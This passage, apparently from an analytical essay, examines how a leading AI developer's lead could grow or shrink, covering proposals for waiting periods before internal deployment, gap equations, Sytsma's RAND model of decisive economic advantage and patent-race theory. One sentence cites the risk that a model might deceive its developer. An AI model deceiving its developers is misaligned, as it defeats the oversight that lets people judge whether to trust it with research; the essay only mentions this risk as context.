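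A week before Patel, Brinton suggested a simpler version in which developers could use only released models for internal research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a period of safety testing that starts when the developer registers a model's exact parameters with an auditor. Until the period ends, the developer could use the model internally only for that testing.

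| Proposal | When the wait starts | Length of the wait | Must the public have access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | After training | 60 to 90 days at first | No |
| Anthropic's voluntary trial | After training | 14 days | No |
| annawang | On registration with an auditor | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | No |
| Brinton | No fixed wait | None | Yes |
| Patel | On public release | At least 90 days | Yes |

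The requirement to release matters more for a decisive lead than the length of the wait. Amodei's rule would let a developer use a model for research after the wait without ever releasing it, whereas under Patel's, rivals could use the same model by then. If the model doubles the speed of research and the leader and its rivals start using it on the same day, the leader's time lead halves. While only the leader has the model, the lead grows.

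This assumes that the public version is equally good at AI research. Patel says it might be sensible for released models to refuse such work, so that foreign rivals cannot use them while American companies wait. If the refusals continued afterwards, followers would gain much less from the release.

Patel argues that if the models are too dangerous to release, as some people believe, they must be far too dangerous to use for building their successors. He says that making a model safe for the public requires solving only some of the problems that a developer must solve before trusting it with that work. This is persuasive when the danger is that a model might deceive its developer, but less so when the danger is misuse. A model that helps a determined stranger make a biological weapon could be reasonably safe for a few vetted researchers to use.

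AdamYedidia finds the essay largely convincing but doubts that a trouble-free public release would be much evidence that a model is safe for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the incentives "would be too perverse". For instance, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, because every day of delay would also hold up its research.

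Other critics think the waits are too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. His estimate comes from the same group's modelling, so it does not independently confirm theirs.

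Anthropic's own 14-day wait delays its research only slightly. If a new model doubles the speed of research, not using it for 14 days puts the company seven days behind where it would have been. If the model makes research only 10 percent faster, the loss is little more than a day. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. The wait slows AI down very little, but for the same reason a leader can adopt it without risking its position.

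### When withholding pays

Secrecy benefits the leader most when it protects knowledge that speeds up the leader's own research, such as a training method or an internal model, because the leader can use that knowledge without selling anything. A product, by contrast, earns nothing until customers have it. A leader that withholds its work needs another source of money and has to find its own mistakes. If its rivals share only with one another, it must also discover more than all of them combined to stay ahead.

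The advantage of secrecy also depends on how long the leader has to maintain it. Rivals lose access at once, whereas the leader's losses build up as revenue falls behind, recruits go elsewhere and errors go unnoticed. Suppose secrecy slows the follower by 20 percent from the first day, while the leader's loss starts at zero and grows by one percentage point a month. Secrecy then raises the leader's relative speed for 20 months and lowers it after that. A leader that expects to reach a decisive advantage within a year should withhold, but one that expects to take five years would do better to keep selling and publishing for most of that time.

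A leader may therefore be open for years while it gathers money, chips and staff, and become secretive only near the end. Its past openness would then be poor evidence of what it will do next. A developer that releases less while its computing power keeps growing may already have become secretive, although safety problems could also lead it to release less.

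## Testing whether the gap closes, settles or keeps growing

A leader that improves faster than its follower does not necessarily pull away for ever, because a follower can learn more from a leader that is further ahead. A single equation can show where the gap ends up. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. It is 0 when the two are level and about 0.7 when the leader is twice as capable. Then

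change in x per year = d − c × x

where d is the speed difference (how fast x would grow if the follower learned nothing from the leader) and c is the catch-up rate. Because catching up goes on throughout the year, c here equals ln 2 divided by the half-life of the gap. A half-life of one year gives a c of 0.69, and a half-life of three years gives 0.23.

The speed difference adds the same amount to x every year, while catch-up removes a fixed share of the gap, so x settles at d/c. Suppose the leader's capability quadruples every year and the follower's would double on its own, so that d is about 0.7. If catch-up alone would halve the gap in one year, x settles at 1.0 and the leader ends up about 2.7 times as capable as the follower. If halving the gap would take three years, x settles at 3.0 and the leader ends up about 20 times as capable.

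In each half-life, x moves half of the remaining distance to its resting point. A leader that starts level, with a three-year half-life, is 4.5 times as capable as the follower after three years and 9.7 times after six. If a leader starts above its resting point, its lead shrinks even though it is faster. For example, a tenfold lead with a one-year half-life would shrink towards 2.7-fold, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the follower had become faster than the leader.

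Once the gap has settled, both actors improve at the leader's pace, because the follower makes up the difference with what it learns. The time lead is then x divided by the leader's growth rate, 1.4 a year in this example. The lead is about nine months for the one-year half-life and 26 months for the three-year one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* uses an equation of the same form, with capability measured on an index. The follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month by learning from the leader, which implies a half-life of about six and a half months. It starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it has less to learn as it gets closer and its own research is slow. If the leader only slows down, the follower never overtakes it as long as the leader still advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. The scenario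 is illustrative, but it shows why a follower that relies on the leader's discoveries can stay close behind for years without being able to pass.

### When the lead makes the leader faster

The speed difference may itself grow with the lead, for instance if better AI does more of the leader's research. Suppose each unit of x adds a to the speed difference. The equation becomes

change in x per year = d + (a − c) × x.

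If a is smaller than c, the gap still settles, but at d/(c − a), which is larger than before. If a equals c, x grows by d every year. If a is larger than c, x grows without limit, by more each year than the year before.

| Feedback from the lead (a) | Final lead, one-year half-life | Final lead, three-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7-fold | 21-fold |
| 0.2 | 4.1-fold | several billion-fold |
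| 0.3 | 5.9-fold | no limit |

The billion-fold lead shows that an assessor should not rely only on the gap having a resting point. With a at 0.2 and c at 0.23, the gap would take decades to settle, and the follower would be hopelessly behind long before then.

We can roughly estimate a from the returns parameter r that Eth and Davidson use. For a small lead, a is about (1 − 1/r) times the follower's own rate of software progress. If the follower's software efficiency doubles twice a year, that rate is 1.39 per year. When r is 1.2, a is then 0.23, just enough to cancel catch-up with a three-year half-life. To cancel catch-up with a one-year half-life, r would have to be 2. So when r is slightly above 1, progress accelerates but the gap can still settle. As progress speeds up, a rises too, so the gap stays bounded only if catch-up also speeds up.

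A self-reinforcing lead can also have a tipping point. Suppose the follower would be slightly faster if the two were level (d = −0.1), a is 0.3, and the half-life is three years. The leader then pulls away if it is more than 4.3 times as capable as the follower, and falls back if it is less than that.

### Whether catch-up strengthens as the gap widens

All these results assume that the follower's annual gain from the leader rises in proportion to x. Recent data on public AI models give this some support. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Across the 12 developers with enough releases, models improved more on their predecessors in the categories, such as coding or mathematics, where the developer had been further behind its best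 rival. A gap that was 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and remained after the researchers adjusted for each model's overall strength.

Their method gives each developer its own usual rate of improvement in each category, so the result means that an unusually large gap tends to shrink, but it may shrink to a lasting gap rather than to nothing, as it does in the equation. The field as a whole did move closer to the top model. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the distance fell by 53 percent for the 10th-ranked model and 66 percent for the 50th.

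This is good evidence against runaway divergence among released models up to September 2026. It is much weaker evidence about models that developers keep for their own research, because LM Arena cannot rank them. Voters may also struggle to tell two very strong models apart, which would make a real gap look smaller.

Data on countries suggest the opposite for followers that are far behind. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib (2003) compared two forms of catch-up. In the exponential form, a wider gap keeps adding to the follower's growth, so every country eventually grows as fast as the leader. In the logistic form, this effect levels off, and a country with too little human capital can keep falling further behind. Productivity growth between 1960 and 1995 fitted the logistic form better.

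Let R be the leader's capability divided by the follower's. Catch-up is exponential if it equals c × (R − 1) and logistic if it equals c × (1 − 1/R). The form used above is c × x. The three are almost identical when the gap is small, but the choice matters a great deal when the gap is large, and they lead to very different final leads when d is 0.7.

| Half-life of a small gap | Exponential | Proportional to x | Logistic |
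|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 year | 2.0-fold | 2.7-fold | no limit |
| 3 years | 4.0-fold | 21-fold | no limit |

With logistic catch-up, the gap grows without limit whenever d exceeds c, even if being ahead doesn't speed up the leader. Bostrom's example of a racing cyclist who drops too far back works the same way. Raman and colleagues found the strongest catch-up among the weaker models, so there is no sign yet that AI developers have fallen that far behind. But every organisation in their data could already build a competitive language model. A country with few researchers and no large data centres is more like the countries that fell behind.

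### A model of decisive economic advantage

A single capability ratio leaves out how widely each side uses its AI and how many computer chips it has. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the research organisation RAND in February 2026, contains the fullest published model of how these factors affect one another. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as an early lead that reinforces itself, widening the gap until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter.

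Whether a country has a decisive economic advantage depends on the direction of the gap as well as its size. A rich country whose lead is shrinking doesn't have one, while a country slightly ahead might if its lead is growing. The term refers to income rather than force, and Sytsma leaves open whether such an advantage would turn into military or political dominance. Either a decisive strategic advantage or years of ordinary investment could produce a decisive economic advantage.

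The model has two economies and three gaps, each the logarithm of a ratio between leader and follower. The technology gap, x, compares how good their AI systems are. The deployment gap, z, compares how widely they use AI to do work. The hardware gap, h, compares how much AI their chips, data centres and power supplies can run. The gaps change as follows:

change in x per year = φ + f × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

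change in z per year = ξ + ρ × x − v × z − τ × (z − h, if positive)

change in h per year = ψ + μ × y − w × h

Here y is the income gap. The letters f, v and w replace Sytsma's notation.

| Term | What it represents | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | A temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| f | The effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
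| β | How much the leader learns from using AI more widely | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| v | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income the leader turns into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| w | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | 0.10 to 0.37 |

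The coefficient f plays the same role as a − c in the single equation. It is negative when diffusion outweighs any self-improvement and positive when self-improvement is stronger. Learning depends on the smaller of z and h because a country learns only from the AI it can run. If the leader wants to deploy more than its hardware allows, τ brings deployment back down.

Income depends on technology, deployment, and ordinary capital such as machinery and buildings. If investment responds quickly, the income gap equals x plus z, or x plus h when hardware is scarce. If investment responds slowly, the gap takes longer to open. In Sytsma's model, slow investment never turns a widening gap into a closing one, because capital eventually follows productivity.

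### Two loops that do not need self-improving AI

If f is positive, the gap grows without limit for every combination of the other values that Sytsma considers. He finds that it can also grow without limit when f is negative and technology steadily diffuses to the follower. Let u stand for −f, the rate at which the technology gap would close by itself.

When hardware is plentiful, the leader can benefit from a deployment loop, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel. Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. Suppose the technology gap stays at 1. The deployment gap then settles at ρ/v, and learning from it adds βρ/v to the technology gap each year, while diffusion removes u. The technology gap therefore grows if

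β × ρ > u × v.

When hardware is scarce, wider use depends on buying more chips, and money becomes part of the loop. The leader's higher income pays for hardware, the hardware lets it run more AI, and running more AI improves its technology and raises its income again. With the technology gap held at 1, the hardware gap settles at μ/(w − μ), so the gaps grow if

β × μ > u × (w − μ).

The strength of the shortage, τ, does not appear in this condition. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it does not bring the follower closer if the leader can outspend the follower on new chips. Sytsma therefore calls hardware a possible "moat", a barrier that protects whoever already has more of it.

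*Decisive Economic Advantage* includes sample sets of values for different possible futures. The "stable gap" set has moderate diffusion and weak learning, while the "development flywheel" set has faster diffusion but very strong learning. Putting both sets into the two conditions gives a surprising result.

| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| u, v and w | 0.15 each | 0.20 each |
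| β, ρ and μ | 0.2, 0.4, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Plentiful hardware: βρ against uv | 0.08 > 0.0225, so it widens | 0.81 > 0.04, so it widens |
| Scarce hardware: βμ against u(w − μ) | 0.010 < 0.015, so it closes | 0.09 > 0.02, so it widens |

The "stable gap" eventually widens or closes, depending on the hardware supply. With plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gaps would eventually double about every five years, so a twofold lead would become fourfold and then sixteenfold. With scarce hardware, they would eventually halve about every 32 years. Over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates, such a slow decline looks like a lasting lead.

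This case is also close to the boundary. If μ rose from 0.05 to 0.065, the gap would widen even with scarce hardware. Sytsma chose the scale so that μ roughly matches the share of national income a country adds to its AI infrastructure each year, so the country would be adding about 6.5 percent instead of 5. In late 2025, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was running at about 0.4 percent of world income.

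In the "development flywheel" case, the gap widens whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. The logarithmic gaps double in about one year with plentiful hardware and in about four and a half years with scarce hardware. Deployment soon outgrows hardware, so most of the later growth comes from reinvested income rather than from the flywheel.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Because nobody knows the right values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times. He drew most values at random from the ranges above, with every value in a range equally likely, and tried head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months with both fast and slow investment. He counted the runs in which the leader's average income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire national income.

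In about 21 percent of runs the gap eventually closed, and in 51 percent it reached a hundredfold. In the remaining 28 percent the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average. Many leads that count as self-reinforcing in the model would therefore look ordinary for the first 20 years.

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. Under fast investment, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a two-year one. The share of runs that converged hardly changed. This follows from the equations, in which a head start changes the size of the gap and the coefficients determine whether it grows or shrinks.

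Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive f. Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop and only two through the deployment loop. Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to reach that gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

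He also tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips and supply chains, which weakens learning and reinvestment and makes the technology and hardware gaps close faster. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy succeeded.

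| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |

Medium-strength denial lowers f by 0.04. If f starts at 0.25, the midpoint of its positive range, it falls to 0.21, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. Without self-reinforcing technology, the same policy weakens several links of a loop that needs all of them. In the "development flywheel" case with scarce hardware, the policy lengthens the doubling time of the gaps from four and a half years to more than 12.

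These success rates depend on how strong Sytsma assumed the policies were. A policy that lowered f by 0.3 instead of 0.04 would do far better against self-reinforcing technology, but he gives no reason to think a follower could achieve that. The results for runs without self-reinforcing technology rest on only about 80 cases.

Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than strong action. Acting early did help when technology was self-reinforcing, as strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it began soon enough. But without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points. In a linear model, a policy that makes the gap start closing will do so however wide the gap is. Delay matters mainly because the leader may reach a hundredfold gap before the policy has time to work.

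### How much depends on the chosen ranges

The share of runs that end in dominance depends on the range of f that Sytsma sampled, so it is not the probability of dominance. He drew f evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and a positive f means the gap diverges from the start. About 62 percent of the draws were positive, so roughly 2,500 runs could not converge. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged and only 5 percent reached a hundredfold gap.

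An assessor can reweight the results by changing the probability of self-reinforcing technology. If that probability is 10 percent instead of 62 percent and everything else stays the same, the share of hundredfold gaps falls from 51 percent to about 13 percent. At 50 percent, the share is about 42 percent.

Sytsma replies that he chose wide ranges to avoid ruling anything out, and that the results describe patterns rather than forecasts. This is a reasonable defence of his claim that several routes could lead to dominance. It does not support his statement, in his summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". His evidence for that statement is the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap, which depends on the ranges he chose.

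Another problem is that Sytsma uses the upper limit of 0.50 as f, which multiplies the size of the existing gap, but his calculation gives how much faster the leader improves, which is d in the single equation. He starts from estimates that automated research could make AI software improve about four times as fast. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the extra speed survives diffusion. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5 a year. Using this number as f has the same effect as using it as d only when x is 1, a 2.7-fold lead.

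The mistake matters because the gap can settle under a constant speed difference but keeps growing if f is positive. With a three-year half-life and a d of 0.5, the lead settles at about ninefold. With an f of 0.5, the logarithmic gap doubles every 17 months. The estimates behind the upper limit therefore don't show that f could be that high, although other evidence might.

At the other end, the range leaves out fast catch-up. An f of −0.30 means a half-life of 2.3 years, but surveys of industrial innovation suggest that a competent rival catches up with a half-life of one to three years. If the half-life for technology is one year, the "stable gap" case converges even with plentiful hardware, because uv rises to 0.10, above βρ at 0.08. The "development flywheel" case still diverges, but only narrowly when hardware is scarce.

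Sytsma tested several other choices and found that they mattered little. Lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to a fiftyfold gap changed the share of extreme outcomes by about one percentage point. Giving capital a much smaller share of income changed the share of diverging runs by less than one percentage point. None of these checks varied the range of f, on which the headline numbers mostly depend.

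### Straight lines and missing workers

The model's equations are linear, so a feedback keeps the same strength whether the leader is twice or a thousand times as capable as its rival. Sytsma calls this a first approximation. He acknowledges that if catch-up strengthened as the gap widened, fewer cases would diverge, and a gap that would have grown without limit would instead become "very large, but finite".

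The finite gap need not be very large. With d at 0.7, a at 0.3 and a three-year half-life, the lead grows without limit in the single equation, but it settles at about 6.5-fold if catch-up is exponential instead of linear. Logistic catch-up would be worse for the follower than linear catch-up, so the linear assumption does not clearly favour either side. An assessor most needs to know whether this follower can still learn from this leader when it is far behind.

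The model also assumes that AI can do every job a person can, so the economy never runs short of human workers. In an appendix, Sytsma instead treats people and AI as imperfect substitutes. If AI supplied half of the effective labour, 10 percent more AI would increase effective labour by only about 5 percent. This weakens every loop that runs through deployment. Sytsma argues that the weakening disappears as AI takes over more of the work, so it would delay a decisive economic advantage without necessarily preventing one.

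This reply holds only if AI and people are fairly good substitutes. If some essential tasks still needed people, adding more AI would help less and less, because those tasks would limit everything else. The weakening would then grow with deployment instead of disappearing. Sytsma's appendix does not examine that case, though it is a natural concern for the years before AI can do everything.

A hundredfold income gap would also require extraordinary economic growth. If the two actors started with equal incomes, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percent a year relative to the follower's to open that gap in 20 years. If the follower grew at 2 percent a year, the leader would have to grow at 28 percent. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent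 is a more reasonable expectation. If the leader grew at 5 percent and the follower at 2 percent, the leader would be only 1.8 times as rich after 20 years.

Moll and Imas think AI capabilities are already exploding but that this will take a long time to show up in national income. Others disagree, including Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more, enough for a hundredfold gap. Sytsma's 20 years also begin only once AI can replace all human labour, which may happen well after 2026. Slow growth before then would postpone his scenario rather than refute it.

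### Testing a real gap

Sytsma recommends watching for a change from convergence to divergence, not only for milestones in what AI can do. An assessor can look for this change without estimating every coefficient. If the single equation holds, three measurements of x at equal intervals are enough. The test uses q, the second increase in x divided by the first. If q is below 1, the gap is heading for a resting point. If q is 1 or more and the gap is growing, it will keep growing without limit.

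Suppose x is 0.20 in one year, 0.50 the next and 0.68 the year after. The increases are 0.30 and 0.18, so q is 0.6. The gap will settle at 0.20 + 0.30/(1 − 0.6), or 0.95, which is a 2.6-fold lead. If the third measurement had been 0.90, q would have been 1.3 and the gap would have kept growing.

An error of just 0.05 either way in the third measurement can put the predicted final lead anywhere from 2.1-fold to 4.4-fold. Three measurements are also too few to distinguish a lasting change from a single breakthrough, so an assessor should repeat the test as new data arrive and include internal models if possible.

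The test should cover deployment and hardware as well as technology, because one gap may close while another widens. Sytsma points out that efficiency gains like those behind DeepSeek's R1 can close the capability gap without closing the infrastructure gap. If the hardware loop is strong enough, the leader can then use its larger stock of chips to reopen the capability gap.

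## Allowing for rivals who choose how hard to race

The equations for the gap assume that a follower does the same amount of research whether it is a month behind or ten years behind. In practice, followers decide how much to spend based partly on what they know about the leader. A follower may give up if it sees no hope of catching up, and the gap then widens faster than the follower's past speed would suggest. If it thinks it has a chance, it may double its budget. It may also try *leapfrogging*, which means passing the leader without going through every step the leader took. Countries with few landlines did this when they went straight to mobile phones.

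Secrecy therefore affects how hard rivals try as well as what they learn. In 1942 the German army gave up control of its nuclear research after concluding that a bomb would come too late for the war. The follower had effectively dropped out, but the leader, the United States, did not know this. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project until late 1944, when American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had achieved.

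### When a small lead ends the race

Economists have studied such choices mostly through patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and the others get little or nothing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyzes when a firm with a small lead can make its rivals quit.

In the simplest model, two firms race to patent the same discovery. A firm's chance of making the discovery in any month rises with the time it has already spent looking. The patent would pay for one firm's research but not for two, and a firm that stops cannot restart. If one firm has any head start, the other drops out at once, even though it might have won by luck.

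The follower quits because research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile only with experience. The leader is the first to gain enough experience that it would carry on whatever its rival did. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and would quit. It can foresee this from the start, so it has no reason to spend anything.

A numerical example shows how much the race depends on what the two rivals can see. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and winning it takes ten steps, each of which costs 8 and takes a month. A firm racing alone spends 80 and makes 20. If two firms start level and both go all the way, each has an even chance of winning and an expected loss of 30. Now suppose one firm starts a step ahead, and either can go twice as fast by paying 9 a step.

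If the leader can see the follower's progress, it goes at the ordinary pace and hurries only when the follower does. It cannot lose, and it spends at most 81, for nine fast steps. The follower knows this and quits, so the leader finishes alone at the ordinary pace, spending 72 and netting 28.

If neither can see the other until one finishes, the ordinary pace is risky for the leader, because it then needs nine months. A follower that hurries through the last four of its ten steps can finish in eight months, spending 84 and making a profit of 16, while the leader will have spent 64 for nothing. The leader could prevent this by hurrying through every step. But if the follower expected that, it would stay out, and the leader would have spent an extra 9 unnecessarily.

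Either side could exploit a predictable rival. If these are their only plans, there is one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. In it, the leader hurries 31 percent of the time, and the follower enters about 10 percent of the time. The follower wins about 7 percent of races, although its expected profit is still zero. The leader's expected profit falls from 28 to 19, and it bears this cost even when the follower has not entered.

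Fudenberg and colleagues found much the same in a fuller model, where each firm can advance zero, one or two steps per period and sees its rival's moves one period late. Firms that are level race at full speed unless the finish is too far away. A follower one step behind may try to catch up, but a follower two or more steps behind quits. Halving the delay halves the lead at which the follower quits, and as the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough to make it quit. Roughly, a follower stays in the race only if it could close the gap before the leader noticed. A leader that wants rivals to give up therefore has good reason to spy on them, and a follower has good reason to hide its progress.

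Luck can also keep the race going. In another of their models, firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final one. A follower may make the preliminary discovery first and become the favourite. Depending on the costs, the follower quits at the start, races until a certain date, or stays in unless the leader completes the first stage early enough. The model assumes that everyone hears about the preliminary discovery immediately. A leader that kept it secret would withhold news that might have made its rival quit.

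This creates a dilemma for a secretive leader. In the ten-step race, a follower that does not know the leader's position should continue if it thinks its chance of winning exceeds its remaining cost divided by 100. That threshold is 80 percent at the start but 40 percent with five steps left, because the follower has already spent half the cost. So a leader that hopes to discourage rivals should reveal its lead early but keep its methods secret.

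But showing a lead deters rivals only if coming second is worth little. DeepSeek, for example, gained users and prestige with R1 even though OpenAI's o1 had come first. The prize may also be much larger than the cost of racing. A follower with a one-in-twenty chance of winning should not spend 80 on a prize of 100, but it should if the prize is 10,000. A state that expects the winner to dominate it has even more at stake. If it would lose as much by being beaten as it would gain by winning, the minimum chance of winning at which it should enter the ten-step race falls from 80 percent to 40 percent (or it should try to stop the leader by force). So the result that a tiny lead ends the race applies better to a race for a drug patent than to a contest for decisive strategic advantage.

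### Who tries hardest

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two players choose how far to move on each turn, with no luck involved. From most positions, one player is safe because the other could not catch up without spending more than the prize is worth. The safe player then moves at the pace it would choose alone, and the other does nothing. From the remaining positions, whoever moves first hurries until it is safe and then slows down. Competition therefore affects the winner's pace only in the first stage of the race, if at all.

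Who wins depends not only on who is ahead but also on how much each player values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each makes progress. A government that is behind could still make its rival quit if it cares about AI far more than the rival does. The model also implies that a leader may be working slowly because it has already won, rather than because it is complacent.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress depends partly on luck. The leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. If effort produces speed, a lead tends to grow because the follower is discouraged, even if the two are equally capable. A follower can avoid this by staying close. It might also gain by pretending to be further behind than it is, because a leader that thinks the gap is wide will make less effort.

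Laboratory tests give this theory mixed support. In Daniel Zizzo's 2002 experiment, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, tied players invested more near the end of the race. But leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025) found a pattern closer to the theory, in which tied players made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least. Players also invested much more after a round in which they had benefited from a knowledge spillover. Leaks may therefore help a follower both by giving it knowledge and by making it try harder.

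Players in Kassab and Xie's model could see each other's positions, but real competitors often cannot. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, modelled firms that improve an invention in secret and choose when to reveal it. A firm that waits can reveal something better, but a rival may reveal its own invention first. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that stronger patent rights do not necessarily make firms disclose more. A government therefore cannot assume that better legal protection would make a leader reveal its hidden work.

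### How easy copying keeps rivals level

Patent races end when somebody wins, but AI developers have to keep improving. Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers modelled a race without a finish in 2001. Two firms compete in each industry, and the follower must match the leader's technology, through its own research or by copying, before it can pass. Firms that are level have the most to gain from innovating, because moving one step ahead frees them from a close competitor. A leader that is already far ahead gains little from going further.

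They found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because it makes firms level more often. Too much imitation slows growth, because an innovator loses its advantage before earning much from it.

In a 2005 paper, Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a simpler version in which nobody can be more than one step ahead. Let n be the rate at which each of two level firms innovates. Let m be the rate at which a follower catches up through its own research, and h the rate at which it catches up by copying. The share of the time that the two firms are level is

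(m + h) / (2n + m + h).

Suppose n is 0.5 a year and m is 0.2. The leader does no research while it is ahead because a second step would gain it nothing. The frontier therefore advances only when the firms are level.

| Rate of catching up by copying (h) | Share of time level | Advances in the frontier per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.50 |

If the leader's secrecy cuts h from 0.8 to 0.1, the average lead lasts more than three years instead of one, but the frontier advances less than half as fast. The table holds n constant, but firms would probably innovate less if rivals could copy them easily, which would reduce the benefit of copying.

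The leader rests because it wants only profit and can gain no more of it. A leader that wants a decisive advantage, or whose AI systems speed up their own development, has reason to continue. Secrecy then lengthens its lead without slowing it down, which is more dangerous than a longer lead held by a leader that rests. If the leader does rest until it sees a rival getting close, secrecy helps the follower, because the leader will rest for too long.

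The 2005 paper also compared British industries between 1973 and 1994 and found that innovation was highest where competition was moderate and lower where it was very weak or very strong. This fits the theory, in which strong competition spurs firms that are level with their rivals but discourages followers, who would earn little by catching up. However, the paper measured innovation by patents in ordinary industries, where firms were not seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

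### Whether knowledge now spreads more slowly between firms

If followers in most industries have been falling further behind, a leader in AI might expect to keep its lead more easily than the older surveys of imitation suggest. *The Best versus the Rest*, a 2016 OECD paper by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, studied this gap in 24 countries. It compared the frontier, defined as the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry, with all the other firms.

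Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8 percent a year at the frontier and by 0.6 percent elsewhere. In services, the rates were 3.6 and 0.4 percent. At those rates, the gap widened by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in services. It widened more where governments had done less to open markets to competition.

These figures exaggerate how far any particular leader pulled away, because the researchers chose the top 5 percent afresh each year, so faster firms replaced those that slipped back. The researchers also measured output in money, so a firm that raised its prices could look more productive without having learned anything.

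Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates looked for the cause of a related change in the United States, where fewer new firms have been starting, workers have been changing jobs less often and large firms have gained market share. They used a step-by-step model like Aghion's to compare four possible causes: lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies, higher costs of starting a firm, and slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers. Slower diffusion accounted for the largest part of the change, and for more than half of most of the trends. As further evidence, they showed that the firms with the most patents had obtained a growing share of new patents, which those firms may have used to keep followers out.

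But Akcigit and Ates inferred diffusion indirectly, by finding the value that made their model fit the data, so a cause missing from the model could look like slower diffusion. One candidate is slower growth of the labour force, which reduces the need for new firms. Hugo Hopenhayn, Julian Neira and Rish Singhania argue that this explains much of the fall in the rate at which new firms start. Maarten De Ridder instead emphasises software and other intangible assets, which are expensive to build but cheap to use on a larger scale, and so favour firms that are already big.

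Ernest Liu, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi offer an explanation based on how much firms choose to invest. When interest rates fall, profits in the distant future become more valuable today. Both leaders and followers then invest more, but leaders respond more strongly, because a follower has to get through years of fierce competition before it can earn a leader's profits. Followers become discouraged, and the gap widens even if knowledge spreads as easily as before.

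Which explanation is right matters when assessing a lead in AI. If followers have merely stopped trying, a government could bring one back into the race with money, but if knowledge spreads more slowly, a follower that spends more will still struggle. The evidence shows that gaps between firms can widen for a decade, but it is weak evidence that secrecy was the cause. Patents publish the invention they protect, so even Akcigit and Ates's preferred explanation is mostly about legal barriers rather than secrecy. And among released AI models, followers moved closer to the leader up to September 2026.

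### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

In all these models, the worst outcome for a racer is to lose. If the technology could also harm everyone, including the winner, each side has a reason to hold back. What each side knows about the other affects whether it holds back.

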